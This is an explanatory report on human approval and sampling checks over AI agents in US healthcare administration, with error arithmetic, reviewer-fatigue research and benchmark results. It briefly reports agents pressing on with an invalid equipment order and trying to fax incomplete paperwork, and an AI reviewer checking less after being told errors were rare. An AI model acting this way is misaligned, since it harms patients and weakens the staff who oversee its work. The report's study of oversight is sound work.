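# Human approval steps in automated healthcare administration

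## Automated administrative work and where people approve it

Healthcare administration is the paperwork that surrounds treatment: booking appointments, asking insurers for permission, billing, and sending patients to the right service. It costs the United States more than $1 trillion a year, almost a quarter of the country's healthcare spending, according to *The $1 Trillion Problem AI Still Can’t Yet Solve* (Handler, 2026). Much of the work involves moving information between computer systems. During more than 100 hours of observation for *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026), staff routinely did this across separate systems such as patient records, insurers' websites and fax software.

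Hospitals and insurers now give some administrative work to AI agents. An agent is an AI system that uses software to carry out a task over several steps, unlike a simple chatbot, which only writes text. Many of these workflows include an approval step, where the work stops until a person accepts, changes or rejects what the agent proposes. That person may catch a mistake before it takes effect, and also becomes responsible for the decision. The central question is whether approvers find the agent's errors or mainly take on responsibility for them.

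### What an agent does differently

Automation is not new in healthcare administration. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from a US health policy organisation, notes that insurers have used decision trees to approve treatments for some time. Other administrative work uses scripts that click through a website in the same order every time, a technique called robotic process automation. These scripts can break when the website's owner moves a button.

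An agent starts from a goal, such as getting a scan authorised. A language model reads the screen, picks an action (open the chart, copy a diagnosis code, attach a file), looks at the result and picks again until it treats the task as finished. Because nobody has to write out every step in advance, an agent can handle a changed page or an unusual case better than a fixed script can, but it is also less predictable.

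*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compared a script with an agent for fetching 69 patients' mammography and breast ultrasound reports from a laboratory's website. The script handled 98.9% of the documents correctly and the agent 96.5%. The script took 16 seconds per patient and cost 3 US cents per report, while the agent took 207 seconds and cost 19 cents. The conditions suited the script, since the website was stable, flexibility brought no advantage, and the agent ran on a small, cheap model.

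The more useful result for approval steps is that the agent's performance varied more between two rounds a week apart. A faulty script tends to repeat its fault, so a tester can find it once and fix it. Because an agent may handle a case correctly one day and wrongly the next, a hospital can predict less about the next case from a test beforehand, which is the practical argument for having a person look at each one.

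### One scan, from the doctor's order to the bill

Prior authorisation is an insurer's decision, before treatment, on whether it will pay. In *χ-Bench*, Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026) built a simulator of this work, with a rulebook they developed with clinicians and managers at Johns Hopkins Medicine. In one invented case, a 67-year-old man has just been diagnosed with lung cancer, and his doctor wants a whole-body PET/CT scan to see how far it has spread.

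A hospital first has to find out whether a scan needs the insurer's authorisation. Fierce Healthcare's *Four health systems, including Ochsner and Denver Health, go live* describes a check that shows the answer in the patient record, so staff no longer have to phone or fax the insurer or retype details into its website. The doctor sees the result and continues without a separate approval step.

For this scan, the payer (the insurer or public programme that pays for care) wants four documents as evidence: a specialist's note, an earlier CT report, a pathology report, and a statement of how the scan would affect treatment. The hospital has the pathology report on file but has left it out of the request, and nobody has written the statement. An agent should attach the report and ask the doctor for the statement. The first possible human approval is the doctor's agreement to the statement's text.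 A member of staff may also check the whole request before the agent submits it. If a page is still missing, the payer can ask for it, but the review then waits for the hospital's reply.

This part of the process is changing quickly. When the new check went live in August 2026, it did not yet prepare or submit the medical evidence (Axios, *Insurer reviews get an automation boost*, 2026). By December, an insurer and a Louisiana health system were testing AI to automate most of the request (Pifer Parduhn, *Humana, Ochsner partner on AI prior authorization pilot*, 2026).

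The request then reaches the payer's utilisation management team, which judges whether the care is medically necessary and covered. After intake and routing, a nurse compares the patient's record with written criteria. One policy in the simulator lists nine criteria for a sleep study, including symptoms that have lasted at least 30 days. The nurse can approve the request, ask for more information or pass it to a physician, but cannot refuse it. The physician can refuse it, and may first discuss the case with the ordering doctor in a peer-to-peer call. Both the nurse who approves a request and the physician who decides one may be signing off material that software has prepared. Optum, which sells such software, says most payers using its tool start by having AI organise the information and a human reviewer make the determination, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Optum rolls out AI-powered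 prior authorization tools for payers, providers*. A federal rule gives many payers 72 hours to decide urgent requests and seven days to decide standard ones.

If the payer refuses, the patient or doctor can appeal to another reviewer and, after a second refusal, to an outside body. If the payer approves, the man has his scan and the hospital turns the visit into billing codes. A coder may confirm these before the hospital sends the claim. The payer can still question the claim and may want to replace a code with one that pays less. From 2028, an Illinois law will require a person to make or review each such change, according to *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* from Becker's Payer Issues.

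### Scheduling, billing and triage

Scheduling is the simplest of the four workflows. An agent takes a request by phone or message, identifies the patient, works out what kind of visit they need, finds a free slot and books it. Staff may approve every booking or only the complicated ones, such as a procedure that needs a particular room and surgeon.

In billing, software suggests codes from the clinical note, assembles the claim and sends it to the payer. If the payer rejects the claim, someone has to decide whether to write the money off, correct and resubmit the claim, or appeal. Billing mistakes can make the payment too high or too low. KFF observes that AI records of patient visits can help providers maximise payment by assigning codes with higher rates.

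Triage means sorting patients, messages or referrals by urgency and sending them to the right service. An agent might read a message about chest pain, give it an urgency level and place it in a queue. A nurse may confirm the level before the message moves, or may see it only when it reaches the top of the queue. In the second case, if the agent set the level too low, which clinicians call under-triage, the nurse can't catch the error until the message reaches the top.

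### When a person gets involved

Approval before an action is the strictest arrangement, because nothing happens without a decision. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) puts it at the top of a four-level scale for medical AI. At that level, an agent gathers earlier results, drafts an order and queues it for sign-off. One level down, the system recommends and the person does the rest. A person can accept a finished draft with a click, without thinking about its contents as they would have to when writing the order themselves.

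A hospital or payer can also let the action go ahead and review all cases or a sample afterwards. This removes the wait for approval, but the reviewer can fix only mistakes that are still reversible.

In escalation, the agent finishes ordinary cases and hands the rest to a person. This works only if the agent recognises the cases it should not finish. Handler gives an example from *HealthAdminBench* in which an agent has to process an order for a feeding pump. The required evaluation is in the chart, but it is more than six months old, so the order is invalid. The agent should stop and record why. Many of the systems could read the date but carried on anyway, sometimes trying to fax the incomplete paperwork to the supplier.

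Under monitoring without approval, staff do not routinely examine individual cases. They watch totals such as refusals, complaints and waiting times, and step in when a figure changes. This can reveal a sudden rise in refusals but is poorly suited to finding one wrong refusal among thousands.

Real systems mix these arrangements. Optum says it will automate approvals but never denials, which a person must make. KFF notes that AI systems can help payers make coverage decisions without human involvement.

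### Kinds of error, and what can undo them

Chen and colleagues sorted nearly 6,000 failed attempts by AI agents according to what went wrong, and their categories are useful well beyond their simulator. An agent may record a wrong fact, such as consent that the patient never gave. It may miss a document in the file or misread a rule. The largest group was errors of judgement, in which the agent read the rule and the evidence correctly but still reached the wrong decision. An agent may also never take the required action. In one case, an agent had all the details it needed to request shoulder surgery but left 16 required fields empty, then recommended next steps that it should have carried out itself.

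A reviewer's chance of catching an error depends on the type of error. A wrong fact can look normal on an approval screen, and the reviewer will find it only by opening the chart. A missing document is easy to spot for someone who knows the payer's list. Catching an error of judgement requires a reviewer with the right clinical training and enough time. An action that never happens may produce no approval request. For example, an approval step placed just before submission cannot catch a request that the agent never tries to submit, however careful the staff are.

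Consequences vary at least as much.

| Error | Who bears it first | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Misbooked appointment | Patient and clinic | Rebooking, if the delay does no harm |
| Wrong billing code | Payer, hospital or patient | A corrected claim or a refund |
| Care wrongly approved | Payer and the people who fund it | Withdrawal, but only before treatment |
| Care wrongly denied | Patient | An appeal, which cannot return lost time |
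| Under-triaged patient | Patient | Reassessment, if someone notices in time |

Whether an error can be reversed depends partly on who can notice it. A patient with the wrong appointment will often see the mistake in the confirmation message and ring the clinic. But a patient whose case has been rated less urgent than it is may not know that their message is in the wrong queue, and their condition can worsen while nothing on staff screens shows a problem.

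Patients can at least see a denial, but few contest one. The National Health Law Program's *Prior Authorization in Medicaid* (2025) cites a review of private plans in Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes, in which only 11% of those who received a denial asked the plan to reconsider. For similar plans in 2025, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that 47% of appeals against standard denials succeeded. The two figures come from different data, but together they suggest that appeals reverse around five in every hundred denials and that close to ninety are never appealed. Nobody knows how many of those were wrong. Even a successful appeal doesn't necessarily mean the denial was wrong, as KFF points out, because the original request may have lacked a document.

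Wrong approvals and wrong denials also affect different people. Payers use prior authorisation to avoid spending on low-value care. When they wrongly approve such care, they bear the cost and pass it on to taxpayers or premium payers, and the patient may undergo an unnecessary procedure. When they wrongly deny care, the patient waits or goes without, and their doctor spends time on the appeal. The argument over Medicare's trial of AI in prior authorisation reflects this division. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that federal officials defend the trial as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs, while doctors and patients call it "horrendous" and full of red tape. A single accuracy figure cannot settle such a dispute, because two systems with the same number of errors can burden quite different groups. A rule that people must check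 every denial cannot settle it either, because it protects patients from wrong denials but does not reduce wrong approvals.

### Finding errors or taking responsibility

Rules and promises about human review mostly specify who must decide. In 2025, for instance, many US insurers pledged that medical professionals would review denials made on clinical grounds. Such a pledge makes a qualified person answerable for the decision but does not guarantee that this person reads the file. Being answerable still has some value, because a patient can challenge a named physician's reasoning more easily than a program's output.

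Even without AI, a doctor can approve a decision without properly checking it. According to the National Health Law Program, a former medical director at the insurer Cigna said the company pressed doctors to rush claim reviews and deny care without fully looking at patients' records. This is one person's account of one company. If it is accurate, the reviews gave each decision a doctor's authority but did little to test whether it was right.

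An organisation's own approval records may not show whether reviewers are checking the work carefully. If reviewers accept 99% of what an agent proposes, the agent may be very good, or the reviewers may have stopped reading. The detection rate, which is the share of the errors put before reviewers that they notice, distinguishes the two cases, but an organisation can calculate it only if someone knows how many errors there were.

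## How many errors approval and sampling can catch

The number of errors an approval step catches depends on how many errors reach the reviewer and what share of them the reviewer notices. If an agent handles N cases, a share e of them are wrong, and the reviewer notices a share s of the errors, the reviewer catches N × e × s errors and misses N × e × (1 − s). Suppose an agent prepares 10,000 prior authorisation requests and 200 of them (2%) are wrong. If staff review every request in a hurry and notice half the errors, they catch 100 and the other 100 take effect.

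The hospital could instead let the requests go out and have someone carefully check a random sample. If the sample covers a share r of the cases and the reviewer detects a share d of the errors in it, the reviewer finds N × e × r × d errors. A 5% sample contains 500 requests, of which about 10 are wrong. At 90% detection, the reviewer finds 9 errors and 191 go undetected.

In targeted review, people check only the cases that a rule or model marks as risky. If h is the share of all errors that are in the marked cases, reviewers catch N × e × h × d errors. If the riskiest 10% of requests contain 70% of the errors, a careful check of those 1,000 requests catches 126 errors. The other 74 escape, 14 because reviewers miss them and 60 because they are in requests that reviewers never see.

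| Method | Requests read | Errors caught | Errors that escape | Requests read per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried approval of every request | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Careful random sample of 5% | 500 | 9 | 191 | 56 |
| Careful targeted review of 10% | 1,000 | 126 | 74 | 8 |

All these rates are assumptions, and the ranking depends on them. Targeted review catches more errors than hurried approval only if h × d is greater than s. With the detection rates above, the marked cases must contain at least 56% of the errors for this to happen. If the marking were no better than chance, they would contain 10% of the errors, and reviewers would catch 18.

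*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated two forms of targeted review in the US food-benefit programme. Staff reviewed only the cases that an AI system had flagged, or reviewed those and also carried out ordinary reviews of other cases. When the system flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the simulation's target with flagged cases alone and 25 with the combination. When it flagged all of them, the counts were 21 and 27. The gap remained because only ordinary review could find some types of error. A hospital that adopts targeted review therefore has a reason to keep checking some unflagged cases.

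### When random sampling beats hurried approval

A random sample catches more errors than hurried approval if the share of requests sampled, multiplied by the share of errors reviewers detect in them, is greater than the share of errors approvers notice. A 5% sample with a 90% detection rate catches 4.5% of all errors, so it catches more than approval only if approvers notice fewer than 4.5%. That can happen where staff click through without reading. If approvers notice half the errors, the sample would have to cover 56% of all requests to catch as many.

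The methods in this comparison take very different amounts of work, however. Comparing them at equal effort requires knowing how detection grows with review time. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) uses a curve from search theory. The chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is five minutes, as in Lijo's worked example, a reviewer needs about 3.5 minutes to reach 50% detection and 11.5 minutes to reach 90%. At these review times, hurried approval of all 10,000 requests takes 578 hours of staff time, the random sample takes 96 hours and targeted review takes 192 hours.

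Suppose the staff have only 192 hours. If they divide the time evenly among all requests, each gets 69 seconds, detection falls to 21%, and they catch 41 errors. If they review only a random 10% of requests, they catch 18, and if they review only the riskiest 10%, they catch 126. Reviewing every request briefly catches more errors than reviewing a random 10% at length because, on this curve, the first minute of review raises detection more than the tenth.

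The result can reverse if each case takes time to open. If finding the right chart takes one minute, approvers with 69 seconds per request have nine seconds left to look for an error, and they catch about 6 errors. Reviewers who spend the same total hours on a random sample catch about 17. Administrative work often requires opening the chart, since a wrong fact may not come to light otherwise.

Lijo also calculates how much checking is worthwhile. In the worked example, an escaped error takes 600 minutes to fix later and a caught one takes 10 minutes. Checking then saves time only if the error rate is above κ divided by the difference between those times, which is 0.85%. At the 2% error rate of the 10,000 requests, total time is lowest when reviewers spend 4.3 minutes on each one. They would then catch 58% of the errors and miss about 85.

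A detection rate near 50% can therefore be the point where more checking would take more time than it saves, so it isn't always a sign of carelessness. But this depends heavily on the loss assigned to each escaped error. If that loss is 6,000 minutes instead of 600, the best checking time rises to 16 minutes and only about 8 errors escape. A loss of 600 minutes may be reasonable for a billing claim that staff have to correct and resubmit, but it leaves out the harm to a patient whose cancer scan comes weeks late.

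### What a random sample can measure

Random sampling catches few errors, but it is a good way to estimate how many there are. In the example, the approval records show 100 rejections, which could equally mean that staff caught half of 200 errors, a tenth of 1,000, or all of 100.

A careful check of a random 5% of the approved requests can distinguish between these possibilities. After hurried approval, 9,900 requests have gone through, and 100 of them are wrong. The sample holds 495 requests, about five of them wrong. If the reviewer finds five errors, dividing by the 5% sampled and the reviewer's 90% detection rate gives an estimate of 111 escaped errors. The approvers caught another 100, so they caught about 47% of an estimated 211 errors.

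Five errors are too few to estimate the approvers' detection rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 74%, which still rules out detection rates of 10% and 100%. If the hospital keeps sampling at the same rate until 100,000 requests have passed, the interval shrinks to roughly 41% to 55%.

Reviewing flagged cases cannot by itself show how common errors are overall, because flagged cases differ from the rest. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) describes how the US tax authority audits some returns at random to estimate how much tax people fail to report, and selects others to recover money. It leaves the second group out of the estimate. Critics object that random audits burden people who have paid correctly. Randomly checking an agent's finished work is easier to justify because it requires nothing from the patient.

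Many samples will contain no errors at all, which raises the question of what a clean sample proves. If a share p of cases is wrong, the chance that n random cases include no error is (1 − p) to the power n. To have a probability C of seeing at least one error, the sample has to be at least

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

If 1% of cases contain an error, a reviewer needs to check a random sample of 299 cases to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the reviewer misses one error in ten, the sample needs to be 332. Common failures need far fewer cases. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for auditing how well staff understand work that AI has done, 17 audits are enough for a 99% chance of seeing a failure that affects a quarter of cases.

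The same formula gives a shortcut called the rule of three. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, if a sample of n cases contains no errors, the true error rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the size of the series, the upper limit on the risk still ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100.

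By this rule, the upper limit on the error rate after a clean sample of 500 requests is 0.6%, or 60 wrong requests in 10,000. This limit is not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious limits can be counterproductive when used in later calculations, and recommends using all the available information about the likely rate. A hospital that tested its agent thoroughly before launch can use those results as well as the 500 cases.

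With Lijo's costs, checking each case costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below 0.85%. By the same rule, an organization that wants to end case-by-case checks would need 352 checked cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below that threshold.

A new fault can take a long time to turn up in a small sample. Suppose an update makes the agent misread one insurer's form, which affects 1% of cases. The fault is discovered only when an affected case falls into the 5% sample and a reviewer, who catches 90% of errors, notices it. The chance for each case is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.00045, so the expected wait is about 2,200 cases, by which time around 22 faulty requests have gone out. The wait has a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding 6,600 cases. Hurried approvers who see every request and notice half the errors would first catch an affected request after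 200 cases on average, although they may correct it without realising that others share the fault.

The number of days this takes depends on volume. A clinic that sends 100 requests a week would wait about 22 weeks for the fault to first appear in its sample, while a payer that handles 10,000 a day would see it within hours. A 5% sample can therefore be reasonable for the payer but nearly useless for the clinic.

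### Stopping a whole batch

Long before AI, factories were working out whether to check everything or only a sample. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes a rule from the US statistician W. Edwards Deming. If it costs k₁ to inspect an item and k₂ to fix a faulty one later, the cheapest policy is to inspect everything when the error rate is above k₁/k₂ and nothing when it is below. In one example, a department store spends 25 cents to check a transaction and $500 to correct a mistake later, so the break-even error rate is 0.05%. Since 0.1% of transactions are wrong, the store should check them all.

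Deming's rule assumes that inspectors find every error. If they find only a share s of errors, the break-even error rate rises to k₁/(s × k₂). At 50% detection, the store's break-even rate becomes 0.1%, which equals its actual error rate, so checking every transaction no longer saves money.

The rule also assumes a steady error rate. When the rate is steady, a sample has little value as a filter because the store already knows whether checking is worthwhile. Sampling becomes useful when the rate can change without warning. Acceptance sampling was designed for this situation. An inspector draws a random sample from a batch and uses it to accept or reject the whole batch. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a handbook page from the US standards agency NIST, traces the method's early use to the testing of bullets in the Second World War, when testing every bullet would have left none to ship. According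 to NIST, the method's main purpose is to decide whether to accept a batch, not to estimate its quality.

*Inspection Procedures*, from the quality handbook of the telephone manufacturer Western Electric, describes a plan in which the inspector takes 100 items and accepts the batch if no more than five are faulty. The plan accepts just under 80% of batches with 4% faulty items, 45% of those with 6%, 19% of those with 8%, and practically none of those with 12%.

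A hospital could apply the same plan to an agent's work by holding each day's requests until someone has checked 100 of them. While the agent's error rate stays at 2%, about 98% of batches pass, and any errors outside the sample go out. If an update raises the rate to 8%, the plan stops about four batches in five, and staff can check the remaining requests before the agent sends them. The plan therefore catches most days with many errors, but it lets through most batches when the error rate is low, and it delays every request.

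ASTM, a standards organisation, sets out steps for replacing full inspection with sampling. The user first chooses the level of protection, then establishes whether quality is good enough to justify sampling. A hospital that judges quality from its approval records could easily underestimate its error rate. If staff reject 1% of requests but miss half the errors, the actual error rate is 2%.

### Errors over many steps

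An agent's error rate per case depends on how many steps the case takes. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all t steps succeed with probability p to the power t. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of how AI models carry out long tasks, starts from this formula. A 2% error rate can come from ten steps that are each 99.8% reliable. If the workflow grows to 50 such steps, 9.5% of cases go wrong, and the 10,000 requests contain about 950 errors instead of 200. If each step is 99% reliable, the chance of a run without errors drops below half at 69 steps.

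The formula works as a baseline, but real agents can do better or worse than it predicts. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents work through chains of dependent software requests, one model completed 94.9% of single segments. If errors were independent, it would have a 35% success rate over 20 segments, but it achieved 72.7%. Part of the gap arose because the graders did not recheck every intermediate result. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports the opposite for another model, which succeeded in 22% of long tasks where the formula predicted 33%. The paper attributes this to agents' tendency to persist in a mistake once they have made it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that runs tend either to go well or to fail badly, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

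Because errors can persist through a run, it matters where an approval step is placed. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to trace where the fault began in 95 failed runs by teams of agents on general tasks outside healthcare. The fault typically entered 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. If administrative agents fail in the same way, a person who approves only the finished request is reviewing work built mostly on an early mistake. For example, an agent that opens the wrong patient's chart at the start may produce a request that is perfectly consistent internally. Checking the patient's identity before the agent continues would be quicker than reviewing the finished request and would prevent wasted work.

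### Two checks with the same blind spot

A second approval can catch errors that the first one misses. Multiplying the two reviewers' miss rates gives the share of errors that will escape both, but only if one reviewer's misses are unrelated to the other's. In that case, if two hurried reviewers each miss half the errors, a quarter, or 50 of the 200, will escape.

If the miss rates are m₁ and m₂ and the correlation between the misses is ρ, the chance that both reviewers miss an error is

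m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)).

With a correlation of 0.4, 70 of the 200 errors escape, and with a correlation of 1, both reviewers miss the same 100, so the second catches nothing more. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for pairs of AI checkers. In their example, one checker misses 10% of errors and the other misses 5%. Together they miss 0.5% if their misses are independent, but up to 5% if their misses overlap completely.

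Reviewers who rely on the same information tend to miss the same errors. If an agent's summary omits a page of the chart, a nurse and a physician who rely on the summary will both miss any problem recorded only on that page, whatever their training. A second reviewer may also look less closely after seeing that a colleague has approved the case. The second reviewer is likely to catch more errors by starting from the chart, without seeing the first decision, than by reviewing the same summary.

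AI checkers also make many of the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, k judges with an average error correlation of ρ are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) independent votes. The nine models were therefore equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

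Better models may not solve the problem, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capability increases. Buying the checker from a different developer may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues found that in one set-up, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another set-up, that share rose slightly. Each checker's accuracy mattered about as much as the overlap in errors, so a hospital choosing an AI checker should look at its miss rate on the kinds of cases the hospital handles before considering who made it.

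### Why reviewers miss rare errors

So far s has been a fixed number, but a reviewer's detection rate can fall as errors become rarer. Psychologists have studied this in visual search, where people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag or a tumour in a scan. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an early experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

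Such a rise could happen because people become worse at telling a target from everything else, which researchers call a loss of sensitivity, or because they demand more evidence before reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people demanded much more evidence when targets were rare, with no consistent change in sensitivity. The shift was larger when people were told after each case whether they were right. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

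In most of the studies that Caruso and colleagues collected, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of cases, close to the error rate in the 10,000 requests. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so the true effect may be weaker than the average across studies. Reading a request also differs from searching an image, because a reviewer working through a list of required documents is less free to stop early. The finding is therefore a reason to expect reviewers to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, but it can't be used to estimate the size of that drop in administrative work.

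Reviewers may also miss rare errors because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of cases, and attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, shorter review sessions could help more than telling reviewers to be suspicious.

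Workload makes this worse. According to See, Drury and colleagues, in *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, most industrial inspection tasks have error rates of 20% to 30%. Inspectors miss defects when they have too little time and report defects that are not there when they have too much. They cite a recommended limit of two hours for continuous visual inspection. Western Electric's handbook describes sampling as usually more accurate than full inspection, because inspectors have less opportunity to tire. In the formulas, d can therefore be well above s even when the same person does both jobs.

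Reviewers may also deliberately check less because they trust the agent. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked drafts containing nine figures each. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per draft than when given the true rate, and it passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of drafts instead of none. The experiment involved one AI model and no people, but it isolates the effect of false information about the error rate.

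A more accurate agent can make its approval step less productive. Suppose that, across 10,000 approvals, the agent's error rate falls from 2% to 0.5% and the approvers' detection rate drops from 50% to 35%. Escaped errors fall from 100 to about 33, so patients are better off. But staff now catch only 17 or 18 errors instead of 100, or about one for every 570 requests they read. The case for moving their time to targeted review therefore gets stronger as the agent improves.

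*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven attempts to improve the detection of rare targets, including making people work in pairs and forcing them to slow down. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of cases with frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but this also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines a related idea, in which supervisors plant known targets among the ordinary cases.

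Planted errors also let a hospital measure s directly. If it adds 100 deliberately wrong requests to the queue and approvers catch 50, their detection rate is probably between 40% and 60%. This estimate is tighter than the one from the 5% sample, but it holds only for the kinds of error that supervisors thought to plant. The hospital must also keep the planted requests from reaching an insurer.

### Delays and false rejections

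Approvers also reject correct requests. If they reject 3% of the 9,800 correct requests, they send back 294. They catch 100 real errors in the same period, so about three quarters of their rejections are mistakes. The share is this high because correct requests outnumber wrong ones by 49 to one.

Each false rejection delays a patient's care or takes up staff time. Leaving aside the approvers' own hours, this approval step does more good than harm only if an escaped error is at least 2.9 times as harmful as a false rejection. An urgent referral sent to the wrong queue almost certainly meets that threshold, but a scheduling error that the patient can fix with a phone call may not. Under targeted review, the same 3% rate applies only to the 860 correct requests among the marked ones, giving 26 false rejections. Random samples are checked after the event, so they don't delay anyone.

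Waiting for approval delays even the requests that were correct from the start. If each request spends four hours in a queue, the 10,000 requests wait a total of 40,000 hours, and correct requests account for 98% of that time. A payer with 72 hours to decide an urgent request has room for a four-hour wait, but a two-day wait over a weekend uses up most of the limit.

If managers tell approvers to be stricter and approvers respond only by demanding less evidence before rejecting a request, they will reject more correct requests as well as more incorrect ones. Suppose the share of errors they catch rises from 50% to 70% and the share of correct requests they reject rises from 3% to 8%. They would catch 40 more errors and send back 490 more correct requests, or about 12 for each extra error. Making errors easier to find catches more of them without this increase in false rejections. If the approval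 screen showed the chart page behind each fact and this halved the average time needed to find an error, approvers who still spent 3.5 minutes on each request would catch 150 of the 200 errors instead of 100, based on Lijo's curve.

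## Benchmark tests of administrative agents and the errors they make

The worked example assumed a 2% error rate. Benchmarks offer some evidence of how often agents fail. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to different AI systems and score in the same way. Because the researchers know the correct result of every task, they can count errors that a hospital's approval records would miss. However, the tasks are simulated, so they are a better guide to the kinds of error agents make than to how often those errors occur in a working office.

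### Passing steps but failing tasks

*HealthAdminBench*, by Bedi and colleagues, contains 135 tasks: 60 on prior authorisation, 60 on denied claims and appeals, and 15 on orders for medical equipment. Agents work in four simulated systems (a patient record, two insurers' websites and a fax service) with invented patients. In one of the harder tasks, the agent submits a request on an insurer's website and then records the authorisation in the patient record.

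The tasks break down into 1,698 subtasks, such as opening the right page, entering a diagnosis code or attaching a document. Software checks 1,177 of them, and an AI model grades the other 521, which involve free text such as the argument for an appeal. An agent completes a task only if it passes every subtask.

Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6, using the company's own tool for operating a computer, completed 36.3% of the tasks, the most of any agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, using a similar tool from OpenAI, passed the largest share of subtasks, 82.8%, but completed only 26.7% of the tasks.

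Claude Opus 4.6 completed 73.3% of the equipment orders, 38.3% of the prior authorisation tasks and 25.0% of the appeals. It passed 96.5% of the subtasks for finding information but only 61.3% of those requiring clinical reasoning, such as noticing that a diagnosis does not match the requested procedure.

Handler identifies document handling (downloading a file from one system and attaching it in another) as a major source of failure. That is true of the five agents in the researchers' standard set-up, which passed 44% to 69% of these subtasks. The two agents that used their developers' own tools passed more than 92%. Their weak points were judging the case, writing it up and taking the right final action.

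### Why the scores are hard to compare

Anthropic published newer results in June 2026 in a system card, a document that describes a new model and its test results. A public leaderboard for the benchmark by Bedi and colleagues lists the scores as 51.9% for both Claude Mythos 5 and the older Claude Opus 4.8, 47.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, and 45.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic warns against comparing these scores directly with the published leaderboard. It ran its own version of the benchmark and gave the agents written guidance for each website. It used Claude Opus 4.8 to grade the free text, which therefore graded some of its own work. Each model made one attempt at each task, which leaves a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. The gap between 45.2% and 51.9% could therefore be due to chance.

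An agent's set-up can affect its performance more than the choice of model. In tests by Bedi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 working from screenshots completed 14.8% of tasks in the standard set-up and 36.3% with Anthropic's tool. When it instead received a structured list of each page's buttons and fields, it completed 51.9%, the same as Claude Mythos 5 with Anthropic's tool. Insurers' real websites rarely provide such a clean list. To know how an agent will perform, a hospital therefore has to test it in the set-up and on the websites it will use.

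Anthropic's *System Cards* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) include no score on this benchmark. The June figures may understate what later models can do.

### Errors bunch in certain tasks

If an agent's errors were independent, the compounding formula would predict its task success rate from its subtask success rate. The tasks have 12.6 subtasks on average. The table compares the predicted and actual task success rates for three agents.

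| Agent | Subtasks passed | Tasks completed if errors were independent | Tasks actually completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's tool | 78.4% | 5% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's tool | 82.8% | 9% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with a list of page elements | 89.7% | 25% | 51.9% |

All three agents completed far more tasks than they would have if their errors were independent, so the errors must cluster in certain tasks. Differences in task length explain only part of the gap. If half the tasks had 5 subtasks and the other half had 20, the predicted completion rate for the agent in the top row would rise to about 15%, still well below its actual rate of 36.3%.

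Legal work shows the same pattern. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on 1,235 legal tasks, each with at least 23 criteria and a median of 56. The model met 93.74% of the criteria but met every criterion on only 23.58% of the tasks. If its errors had been independent, it would have fully passed slightly under 23% of the tasks even if each had only 23 criteria, and under 3% if each had 56.

An approver can catch errors somewhat more easily when they are concentrated in fewer tasks. When Claude Opus 4.6 failed a task with Anthropic's tool, it failed about a third of the subtasks, which gives the approver several chances to notice a problem. GPT-5.4 failed more tasks, but only about a quarter of the subtasks in each. A hospital that chose between them by subtask score would pick GPT-5.4 and receive more faulty requests, with fewer errors in each for the approver to notice.

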